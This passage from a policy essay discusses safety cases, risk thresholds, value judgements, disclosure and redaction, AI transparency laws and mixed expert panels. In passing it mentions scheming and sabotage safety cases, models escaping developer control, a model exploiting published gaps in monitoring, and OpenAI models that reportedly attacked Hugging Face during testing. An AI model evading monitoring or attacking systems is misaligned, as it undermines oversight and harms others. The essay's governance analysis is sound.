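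In practice the limits rarely affect a decision. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the workers' limit. This answers the complaint about excessive caution, but if nearly every industry is already below the limit, the disputes that matter are about what is "reasonably practicable", and there is no published number for settling them.

Sometimes the public wants more protection than the death rate alone would justify. Four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993. The death rate in adventure activities had historically been low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for much more dangerous work, such as making explosives. But a public consultation showed that people expected a very high standard of care from anyone who took children canoeing or climbing, and licensing began in 1996.

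The numbers are much harder to estimate for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concedes this and adds that a threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. It still recommends thresholds, partly because a company that fixes one in advance cannot measure the risk first and then decide that amount is acceptable. It proposes that thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, provided that a company which exceeds its threshold and deploys anyway has to explain why, because otherwise the threshold has no effect.

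### How sure a decision-maker must be

Even people who share a definition of severe harm can disagree about how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot settle this without value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

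The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". He listed four outcomes: accepting or rejecting a true hypothesis, and accepting or rejecting a false one. Writing a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses requires deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

For a safety case, the hypothesis is that the system is safe enough. Let *p* be the probability that the case is wrong, *B* the benefit of deploying if it is right, and *H* the harm of deploying if it is wrong. Count refusal as zero. The expected value of deploying is then (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, which is positive when

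*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose two reviewers study the same evidence and agree that *p* is 3%.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the case is wrong | 9*B* | 99*B* |
| Highest tolerable *p* | 10% | 1% |
| Expected value at *p* = 3% | 0.97*B* − 0.27*B* = +0.70*B* | 0.97*B* − 2.97*B* = −2.00*B* |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

Neither reviewer has made a mistake. At 3% the two options are equally good when *H* is about 32 times *B*, so the reviewers disagree about whether the harm would be more or less than 32 times as bad as the benefit would be good. Further tests could bring them to the same decision by moving *p* below 1%, where both would accept, or above 10%, where both would refuse. Between those values they would still disagree, however precisely they measured *p*.

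The formula also leaves out the owner's option of releasing the system to fewer people first and learning from that, because it compares deployment only with refusal. It adds up benefits and harms regardless of whether the same people receive both. A reviewer who believes that nobody should face more than a certain risk, whatever others gain, cannot express that view by choosing a value for *H*.

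It breaks down if the harm has no upper limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. The highest tolerable *p* would then be zero, and no safety case could pass. The paper suggests that the ALARP principle helps, because a "risk owner" may decide to deploy once further precautions would cost grossly more than they achieve. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, so ALARP can help only after someone has put a finite value on the harm. In the British system, it also does not normally excuse a risk above the limit.

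Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin argued that scientists need not weigh the consequences of error, and McMullin left that task to the people who apply their results. On this view, a reviewer should report that *p* is 3% and leave the decision to others. Rudner argued that even reporting 3% means accepting the hypothesis that *p* is 3%, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy-makers.

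The stronger reply is that value judgements enter before anyone reports a number. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses the example of animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Researchers compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals and must choose how large a difference counts as a real effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and a lax one does the reverse. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Testers of AI models face the same trade-off when they choose the score at which a model counts as having a dangerous ability. A decision-maker who sees only "3%" cannot object to that choice, so the owner should state which error the testers tried harder to avoid and why.

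### What a safety framework must provide

To challenge value judgements as effectively as they can challenge tests, critics need four things from a company's or regulator's safety framework.

The owner should first list its value judgements separately from the evidence. The pump's owner might write: "We count deaths and injuries, but not anxiety. We tolerate one death a year per 100,000 users. We judge this across all users, not separately for those who live alone." The third sentence is the most likely to provoke an objection, and also the one an owner is most likely to leave out.

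The framework should also allow counter-cases and dissenting cases. Google DeepMind's reviewers chose their three counter-cases from a longer list of plausible ones. They argued only that the company had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini would cause severe harm. In the counter-case about the company's tests, they gave six separate arguments, any one of which would suffice if strong enough. This makes the critic's task manageable, because someone who doubts a system's safety rarely has the means to prove it dangerous.

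A dissenting case may accept all the owner's evidence and change a value premise. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a bias that arises when people overlook alternative cases that are equally sound technically but rest on different values. They want several cases side by side so that readers can see why reasonable people disagree. The pump's critic could copy the owner's case, replace the third premise with "no group of patients should run more than twice the average risk", and show that the conclusion no longer follows. Critics often lack the time and money to do this, so a framework could require the owner to fund at least one dissenting case and give its author the same evidence.

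The third requirement is a public log of objections and answers, with separate labels for "refuted", "accepted" and "overruled". Without these labels, an owner could mark a moral objection as "closed" and give the impression that evidence had refuted it.

The framework should name the person who decides. An unnamed committee can overrule an objection without anyone having to defend the decision. Naming an executive lets the public hold someone responsible, but it does not give that executive the right to impose risks on strangers. Ministers who answered to Parliament made the judgement about Canvey Island, whereas a company's chief executive answers mainly to its owners.

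### One objection in the log

Suppose 100,000 people use the pump and one of them dies because of it each year. Suppose also that 20,000 users live alone and account for 80% of the deaths. Their annual risk is 1 in 25,000, which is 16 times the risk to everyone else. A remote alarm that calls a neighbour would cost £200 a year for each of them, or £4 million a year in total. Even if the alarms prevented all their deaths, they would cost £5 million for each life saved.

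| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | Patients who live alone bear most of the risk, so the owner should give them the remote alarm |
| Factual claims | They suffer 80% of deaths; the alarm would prevent most of these |
| Owner's answer | The facts are correct, but £5 million per life is too much |
| Value in dispute | Whether patients at 16 times the risk are owed more than the usual spending |
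| Status | Accepted or overruled, with reasons |
| Decided by | A named person, with the date |
| Reopen if | The alarm's cost falls to £40 a year per patient, or deaths rise |

Evidence could refute the factual claims. If hospital records showed that deaths were spread evenly across all users, the objection would lose its basis, and the log should record this. Once both sides accept the figures, further records cannot refute the claim that these patients are owed something extra.

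The owner might cite HSE's benchmark of about £1 million for preventing a death, a 2001 figure taken from the appraisal of road schemes. The alarm would cost five times as much per death prevented, and would meet the benchmark at £40 a year. But HSE also thought higher values appropriate for risks that people are strongly averse to, and the critic could argue that dying alone at night is one of them. The named decision-maker might accept the objection and pay for the alarms, or overrule it and write, "We judge that £4 million a year would do more good elsewhere in the health service." Either entry would be honest, but it would be false to record the objection as "refuted".

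HSE dealt with a similar objection after an inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry, proposed stricter limits than HSE's, with an average risk of 1 in 5,000 a year for workers at a plant and a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public. In its 1992 revision, HSE declined to make the workers' figure a regulatory standard because an operator could change the average by counting temporary staff differently, though it considered the figure a useful check for managers. It adopted the public figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, where it was broadly achievable, and kept its public limit of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants and other industries.

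Barnes wanted more protection for people who live near older plants. HSE overruled Barnes on that point without showing that Barnes was wrong, and accepted the rest. It published its reasons beside the new numbers, so anyone who objects knows which decision to challenge.

### Whether to admit people who are not experts

The simplest reason to let other people write the value entries in such a log is that technical reviewers have no special authority over them. In the early 1990s the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued that when facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent, an "extended peer community" that includes the people affected should also help to judge the quality of the science. The US National Research Council's 1996 report *Understanding Risk* recommended a similar process. Officials, scientists and affected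 people first discuss which questions the analysts should study, then discuss what the results mean, and ask for more analysis if they need it.

Similarly, the UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* tells decision-makers to find out what concerns the public and why, alongside the technical analysis. Non-experts may also know relevant facts, as the Nimrod's ground crews probably did.

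The objection is that this dilutes expertise. HSE reported that many experts thought risk estimates too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp. Some said openly that ordinary people only wanted to hear that there was no risk, and that public discussion would stir up objections to things that did not really bother them. A panel that has to explain failure rates will also have less time to check them. Vivid fears can also draw money away from larger dangers. A critic could say this of the licences that followed the Lyme Bay accident, since the same effort might have saved more lives in a more dangerous activity.

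HSE answered that many people were already worried about nuclear power, and that the final judgement belongs to those who have to bear the risk, who are entitled to the best technical advice. This is persuasive on how much risk to tolerate, but it gives non-experts no authority over whether a valve will fail. The log can keep these questions separate if anyone may enter an objection but it can be marked "refuted" only on evidence. This rule prevents a mistaken factual claim from prevailing because it is popular, and stops experts from dismissing a moral objection as ignorance.

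Value judgements can never be fully separated from technical ones because, as Douglas showed, values also affect technical choices. A patient who lives alone can say what a remote alarm would be worth to her without understanding the dose measurements. To say whether tests on 200 pumps are enough, she would need someone to explain how often such tests miss a dangerous fault. She could then say how many misses she is willing to risk.

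## What to publish and what to withhold

Critics cannot add objections to a public log if they have nothing to read. The patient who lives alone can argue for a remote alarm only if she knows that the owner considered one and decided against it. The six outside reviewers could challenge Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the company had published it. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, urges every frontier developer to publish its safety cases.

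Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information, which rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or left out a bad result. They also accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, and that some details take an expert to interpret. The owner of a safety case therefore has to decide what to release and to whom.

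### Five grades of release

| Grade | What the owner releases | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full case | Every claim, argument and piece of evidence | Anyone can look for missing hazards, weak reasoning and bad tests | That the documents are genuine and complete |
| Redacted case | The same, with marked gaps | Anyone can check the scope and most of the reasoning | That the gaps hide nothing important |
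| Private evidence for trusted reviewers | A redacted case for the public, and the rest for a few reviewers | Reviewers can check the evidence; the public can check who the reviewers are and what they wrote | The reviewers' judgement |
| Plain summary | The main claims, results and conditions of use | Anyone can see which harms the owner mentions, and compare later events with the claims | Nearly all the evidence |
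| Statement of compliance | A sentence naming the standard that the system meets | Anyone can read the standard, if it is public | Everything else |

A nurse who had the insulin pump's full safety case could read the hazard log and notice that it omits allergy. If she had only a summary, she might read that the owner "addressed every identified hazard", which would be true but would hide the omission. If she had only a statement of compliance, she would not learn that a hazard log exists.

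Showing private evidence to reviewers gives the public less than publishing the full case would, but it may give reviewers material that no owner would publish, such as raw logs or interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving an auditor's full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted or summarised version to everyone else.

A summary is worth publishing alongside the safety case, because most patients and ministers will read nothing else. It does damage when the owner publishes it instead of the full case.

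### Reasons to withhold, and how they stretch

Publishing some passages would help people do harm. If testers found wording that gets past a model's safeguards against weapons advice, printing it would defeat the safeguards. Publishing other passages would weaken security. A thief could use a list of activities that a company does not monitor, and so might the model, since developers train models on public text. METR ended its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report with a string of characters of a kind that helps developers filter documents out of their training data.

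Some passages would be valuable to competitors. METR reworded one criticism in that review because the original revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its models between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

These reasons are all legitimate, but they can all be stretched too far. "Commercially sensitive" fairly describes a secret recipe, but it also fits a failed test that would put customers off. A useful check is to ask whether the owner would have published the opposite result. The table applies this check, with some common sense, to four invented passages from the pump's case.

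| Passage | Owner's reason | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| The radio command that changes the dose | Security | Withhold the command, but publish that it exists and who tested its protection |
| The recipe for the tube's lining | Trade secret | Withhold it from the public, but show it to an allergy specialist |
| The alarm failed in 12 of 200 trials | Commercially sensitive | Publish, because the owner would have advertised 200 out of 200 |
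| An engineer's memo doubting the motor | Staff confidentiality | Publish the doubt and the answer, and withhold the name |

The Gemini reviewers propose that when a developer withholds evidence, it should state that the evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. The explanation matters most to an outside reader, because it shows how much a claim depends on the withheld evidence. Redacting one of ten supporting tests is a nuisance, but if the only test is redacted, the reader has no reason to believe the claim.

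Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people hired to break into their systems) on carefully controlled terms. Owners sometimes reply that their material is too secret for any outsider, but this practice makes that hard to defend as a general position.

### METR's review of Anthropic's redactions

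A reviewer who has read the withheld passages can check whether the owner's reasons for withholding them are honest. METR did this for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, using the same four criteria it had applied to the 2025 report.

| Criterion | What METR asked | What it concluded in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much did Anthropic redact, and of what kind? | Five passages, each marked by a footnote |
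| Justification | Are the public reasons right? | Broadly yes, with quibbles about two labels |
| Balance | Does each redaction weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency? | Yes, though Anthropic could release part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Does the hidden text bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

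Anthropic justified four of the redactions as "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. These corrections are small, but publishing them makes it riskier for a company to choose a vague label next time.

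Materiality is the first criterion other organisers should copy. A company can redact fifty harmless passages or a single decisive one, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to their importance. The redacted text hardly mattered in March, but in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic it included most of the best evidence, so readers have to rely much more on METR's word.

The check also had a gap, because METR judged the passages that Anthropic had cut from its report but not whether the report should have included things Anthropic told METR only in private correspondence. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. (Anthropic had done a basic human check of those, which largely reassured METR.) This fact was never in the report, and the public knows it only because METR disclosed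 it. An organiser should therefore ask the reviewer to cover everything they learned, including information that never reached the draft.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 was the first American law to require frontier developers to publish anything about catastrophic risk. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

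The three states use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The states also share the catastrophic-risk threshold that the Gemini reviewers cited from the RAISE Act, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but they count only certain kinds of incident, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's figure as 100 people, but the current Act has 50. New York replaced its original text in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so older summaries can be out of date.

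The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The table covers its chapter on safety and security.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Legal duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
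| Published | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments for each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For government only | Summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework and model report |
| Outside review | Developer must disclose how far it used any | Same | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
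| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the American laws requires a safety case. The framework describes the company's general approach, and the report on each model needs only summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which count as a plain summary in the grades above. California backs these disclosures by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the law in an online archive of AI policy). A company that breaks its own framework also faces a penalty.

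The EU Code comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a model report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. The public gets a summary at most. Under American state laws, the public gets a summary and regulators get little more.

The American laws are weakest on models that a company uses only internally. The company must publish a report once it makes a model available to someone else. For internal use, it sends the state a summary, normally every three months, and all three states exempt those summaries from their public-records laws. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during testing were in this position.

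California and New York let a developer redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the original for five years. But neither state's law assigns an outsider to compare the redacted and original versions.

Illinois provides for an independent check on redactions, though indirectly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its redaction rule in the same section as the duties that the yearly auditor must check, and it lets the auditor see the unredacted documents. An auditor who finds that the developer blacked out a failed test without a proper reason should therefore report it. The Act also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in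 each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

However, the auditor's report has to pass through the developer, which publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. State authorities also receive the redacted copy, whereas Brundage and colleagues would give at least some regulators the full report. The audit checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

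The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The office may also consider asking for more reporting or publication if that would help safety, so critics who want full safety cases made public can send their request there.

### Whistleblowers

These laws also matter for employees who know that a published document is wrong. California forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell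 their directors about the reports each quarter.

The new law's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. David Robinson, who led the work on OpenAI's launch reports, probably would have qualified, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still covers other staff who report violations. The new law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not mention journalists or the public, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general will publish a yearly digest without names.

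Illinois has similar rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that they start a year before the audits do. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and companies that sign the Code promise not to retaliate and to remind staff of their policy every year.

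The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now wants stronger state laws to survive. California is moving in the opposite direction from the bill, and Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) describes the state's November proposals for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

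### A test with undisclosed terms

Under an order, the US government asks companies to show it powerful new models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration finalised its framework for checking these models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month.

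Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies for records on the government's AI testing framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports the group's allegation that the secrecy could conceal manipulation and corruption. The government quickly released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus obtained them and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

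The federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also stopped publishing its research. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear the White House could mute findings the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties might bring the centre more money and attention.

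A government's one good reason for secrecy here is that a company could train its model on published test questions. That justifies withholding the questions, but not withholding which models the test covers, what counts as failure, who decides, or what a company can do if it disagrees. When a manufacturer says its pump meets a public standard, critics can read the standard and argue that it is too weak. If a developer announced that it had passed the federal test, critics could not do the same, and the public could not tell a fair test from a corrupt one. The secrecy also hurts honest officials, who cannot refute Protect Democracy's allegation without showing the documents.

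### Reactors and driverless vehicles

British nuclear regulators are far more open, even though their technology involves serious secrets. A company that wants to sell a new type of reactor in Britain can ask them to assess the design before anyone chooses a site. During the assessment, the company publishes its safety report online, without the parts that are sensitive for security or commercial reasons, and answers comments from the public. The regulators also publish their findings. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation gave interim approval to the French-designed EPR reactor in December 2011, it listed 31 issues that the companies still had to resolve. It gave final approval a year later, after they had resolved them.

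BAE Systems hid the Nimrod's open hazards from its own customer, whereas the EPR's unresolved issues were on a public website and the regulator still approved the design. The comparison with AI has limits, because a reactor assessment takes years and the regulator can refuse approval, which gives the company a strong reason to co-operate. The documents also run to thousands of pages, which few members of the public will read. But a campaign group or a university department can read them, and one reader can be enough to find a missing hazard.

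Aurora, an American self-driving vehicle company, chose a different compromise. In 2021 it published the framework of its safety case online, but not most of the evidence. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. This rests on claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, each of which splits into more detailed claims.

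If an owner publishes only the claims in a safety case, an outsider can check whether the company has thought about a lorry breaking down in a tunnel by looking for a claim that covers it, though she cannot tell whether the brakes work. Publishing the claims reveals few of the owner's secrets and exposes gaps, the kind of flaw that outsiders are best at finding. It is a reasonable minimum to ask of an owner who insists that full publication is impossible, but it should not pass for a published safety case, because it leaves out the evidence.

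### Whether openness makes authors less candid

Engineers write more freely to colleagues than to the public. If they know that a safety case will be published, they may leave out doubts that would look bad in a headline, or raise them by telephone instead, and lawyers will edit what remains. The decision-maker then gets a more polished document that gives a less accurate picture of the risk. A company may also regret publishing and stop sharing, as the Gemini reviewers feared.

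METR's experience gives this argument some support. Anthropic admitted the incomplete scan and a flawed experiment in answer to METR's questions, but not in its public report. The company may have thought these points too minor to include.

METR published both admissions, and Anthropic still gave it private material for later reviews, which counts against the argument that exposure ends candour. In another case, Anthropic settled one of METR's objections in private correspondence and then added the information to its public report. These examples involve only one company and one reviewer, and Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews.

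Secrecy has not reliably produced candour either. The Nimrod safety case was not written for public readers, and it was no franker as a result. Those with a reason to hide things were hiding them from their customer and their superiors. Publication would have added readers with no stake in the aircraft being "safe anyway".

Much of the remaining worry is about individuals, and an owner can address it without withholding the safety case. The Gemini reviewers recommend that the organisation, not a named engineer, should be the author of a safety case, and that it should foster a culture in which people can raise challenges without blame. Drafts and minutes can stay private while the final case and its log of doubts become public. This is consistent with the rule that a named person should answer for accepting a risk, because the executive who accepts a doubt does not need the protection that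 the engineer who raised it may need.

Developers' threat to stop sharing safety cases is more serious, but it works only where sharing is voluntary. If one developer publishes a frank case and its rivals publish nothing, the frank developer looks the most dangerous. Requiring all of them to publish removes that disadvantage. Current laws remove only part of it, because they require summaries, not full cases, and a company under pressure could switch to a summary and still comply.

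A reviewer with access to internal documents can also detect defensive writing. The reviewer can compare those documents with the published case and report whether the company's own staff hold any serious doubt that the public version leaves out. METR already states whether redacted text matters to its conclusions, so this would add one question to its reviews. If reviewers regularly find such omissions, the owner has a problem with candour, and the organiser will know before relying on the case.

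## Panels that seat insiders and critics together

Critics who read a published safety case can only send objections to its owner, who chooses which to answer. On a mixed panel, critics and insiders get the same data and are asked to write a report together. Two panels on radiation and health, one British and one French, tried this around 2000, with very different results. Neither reviewed a complete safety case. The British panel examined the models that convert a radiation dose into a cancer risk, which nuclear safety cases rely on. The French panel recalculated the releases from one group of nuclear sites and the harm those releases might have done.

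### The British committee

Radioactive material that people breathe in or swallow is called an internal emitter. Official estimates of its danger rest largely on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received a single large dose from outside the body. Michael Meacher, Britain's environment minister, thought their experience a poor guide to the effect of taking in small amounts for years. In his foreword to the *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* by Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman, he recalled knowing of growing evidence of long-term harm, and of wide disagreement about whether it was real. He therefore wanted a science committee with "all opposing views fully represented", the first of its kind he had heard of.

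Meacher announced the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) in July 2001. It worked under COMARE, the government's standing advisers on radiation and health, but made its own decisions. Dudley Goodhead, a radiation scientist at the Medical Research Council, chaired it. Of the other 11 members, three came from the National Radiological Protection Board, the state's radiation experts, and one from British Nuclear Fuels, which ran the Sellafield reprocessing plant. Four were academic or hospital scientists. The last three were Pete Roche of Greenpeace, Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign and Chris Busby of Green Audit, an environmental research group.

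Members could tell outsiders what had been said in a meeting but not who had said it, so that people could change their minds without embarrassment. They published summary minutes and could publish technical papers under their own names. The health and environment departments split the cost. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, lists 16 meetings between December 2001 and June 2004, plus a three-day workshop.

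The published remit was to consider the risk models and identify further research, and it included no instructions for handling disagreement. According to COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004), Meacher and COMARE's chairman also asked members to set out their various views, try to reach a consensus, and make the reasons very clear wherever they could not agree.

### A factor of ten or a factor of 300

The members agreed on more than their backgrounds would suggest. They all thought scientists had paid too little attention to uncertainty about internal emitters. For well-studied substances, the true dose might be two or three times higher or lower than the best estimate, and for poorly studied ones the factor could be well over ten. They also agreed that some newly discovered effects, such as damage to cells that radiation had not hit, were real, but they disagreed about whether these effects changed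 the risk.

Bramhall and Busby believed that the models underestimated some risks far more than this. COMARE put their claim at 100 to 500 times, and the Low Level Radiation Campaign's *Minority Report of CERRIE* puts it at 100 to 1,000. Much of their argument was about a cluster of childhood leukaemia at Seascale, near Sellafield. By the standard models, the children's doses were about 300 times too small to explain the number of cases. The campaign concluded that anyone who blamed Sellafield must believe either that the plant had released 300 times more radioactivity than anyone thought, or that the models were wrong by the same factor.

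That choice is sound only if one already blames Sellafield. According to Nuclear Engineering International, about half the committee thought such clusters might be explained by an unidentified infection that could spread when newcomers move into a remote area.

The committee paid for a test of one of the critics' theories. Busby had proposed that a hit from strontium-90, a product of nuclear fission, leaves a cell unusually sensitive, so that a second hit soon afterwards is far more likely to cause a mutation. Barrie Lambert, a radiation expert at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, reviewed the experiments for the committee. He could not rule the effect out completely but found that most of the evidence was against it.

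COMARE then commissioned a comparison between the bomb survivors and three groups with substantial internal exposure: workers at Sellafield, workers at the Mayak plant in Russia, and villagers on the Techa River, where Mayak had discharged its waste. The analysts looked for the largest error the data would allow. The highest upper limit, for leukaemia at Sellafield, was about 14 times the risk among the survivors. The Sellafield data did not separate internal from external doses, so they were a weak test of internal emitters alone. The analysts could rule out a factor of several hundred for the two Russian groups. These results are good evidence against the dissenters' figure, and they also suggest that the majority was right not to treat the official models as precise.

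The ten members who stood by the main report included representatives of environmental groups, so the committee did not simply divide into industry and environmentalists. Almost half of the committee, which had only two dissenters, wanted the government to consider a precautionary approach because of the new biological evidence. A member could reject a 300-fold error as unproven and still want tighter limits, because the case for tighter limits depends partly on inductive risk, or how bad it would be to be wrong. One member, by contrast, thought the models overestimated the danger of low doses. An organiser who seats one campaigner to represent "the critics" will miss such differences. The range of views also makes it harder to argue that the insiders simply outvoted their opponents, although it does not prove the majority right.

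### How the committee broke up

Bramhall and Busby asked for a dissenting statement in the final report, and the committee agreed. Negotiations over the wording lasted three months and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, ended in a shouting match in which the two dissenters told the others to accept their latest draft or nothing. The magazine also cites a report in The Times that environment department lawyers had written to all 12 members, warning that they could be sued for defamation if they printed the statement.

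The committee left it out and gave three reasons. The drafts did not adequately explain the disagreement, the members had a professional duty as scientists not to publish incorrect statements of fact, and some feared that their employers would be legally liable. The two dissenters then refused to endorse the report.

By July 2004 some members were circulating criticism of the unpublished report by e-mail. Elliot Morley, who had succeeded Meacher, called this regrettable and asked officials what lessons they could learn (Hansard, 2004). In *Government gags experts over nuclear plant risks*, published in the Sunday Times on 1 August, Gould and Leake (2004) said that government lawyers had blocked the minority's finding. In September the dissenters published their own report with Dorfman, who had previously co-written Green Audit papers with them. The main report followed on 20 October, and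 COMARE published its response the same day.

The people involved explained the breakdown very differently. Goodhead said the committee had examined everyone's views, and that the evidence did not support the dissenters' hypotheses and often contradicted them. He found an "encouraging degree of consensus" among the other ten. The Low Level Radiation Campaign blamed last-minute intimidation by government lawyers. Marion Hill, a member of the secretariat, had resigned, alleging that the chairman and a colleague were excluding her from the work and that this led to bias. The dissenters printed her letter.

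The Independent reported that Meacher, who had left the government in 2003, accused it of a cover-up. He also complained that the main report gave only one side of the argument over infant leukaemia in Europe after the Chernobyl accident. The committee had in fact analysed the British figures, which had moved in the direction Meacher expected, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

COMARE criticised the two dissenters for writing a lengthy separate text when the rules called for reasons point by point. It also said that members at both extremes never changed their views, and that some were reluctant to consider any data but their own. COMARE had warned ministers of possible failings before the committee began, so it had some interest in being proved right. But it conceded that the main report did not always clearly explain why members disagreed. That admission is the best support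 for Meacher's complaint, because COMARE thought the dissenters had not justified their position.

The official report left out the drafts, so its readers could not judge whether they were as poor as the majority thought. The claims still reached the public through the minority report, which Ireland's government asked its radiation institute to examine along with the main one, according to the record of the Oireachtas (2004), the Irish parliament. Anyone who read only one report missed the other side's answer, a gap that a mixed panel is supposed to prevent.

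### The French group at La Hague

France's panel also followed reports of leukaemia near a reprocessing plant. An epidemiologist, Jean-François Viel, had counted four cases among people under 25 around La Hague in Normandy between 1978 and 1992, compared with an expected 1.4. In 1997 he linked the disease to time spent on beaches and to eating local seafood. Local mothers formed the Angry Mothers group, and a first expert committee worked for six months in bitter conflict.

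The health and environment ministers then asked Annie Sugier, a director at the state's nuclear safety institute, to chair a new Nord-Cotentin Radioecology Group. At first its members came mainly from state bodies and the nuclear operators. *Déconfiner l’expertise sur les faibles doses de rayonnements ionisants* (Remy and Estades, 2006) quotes her account of insisting on including local people and associations. The operators opposed this but gave way once the ministers backed her.

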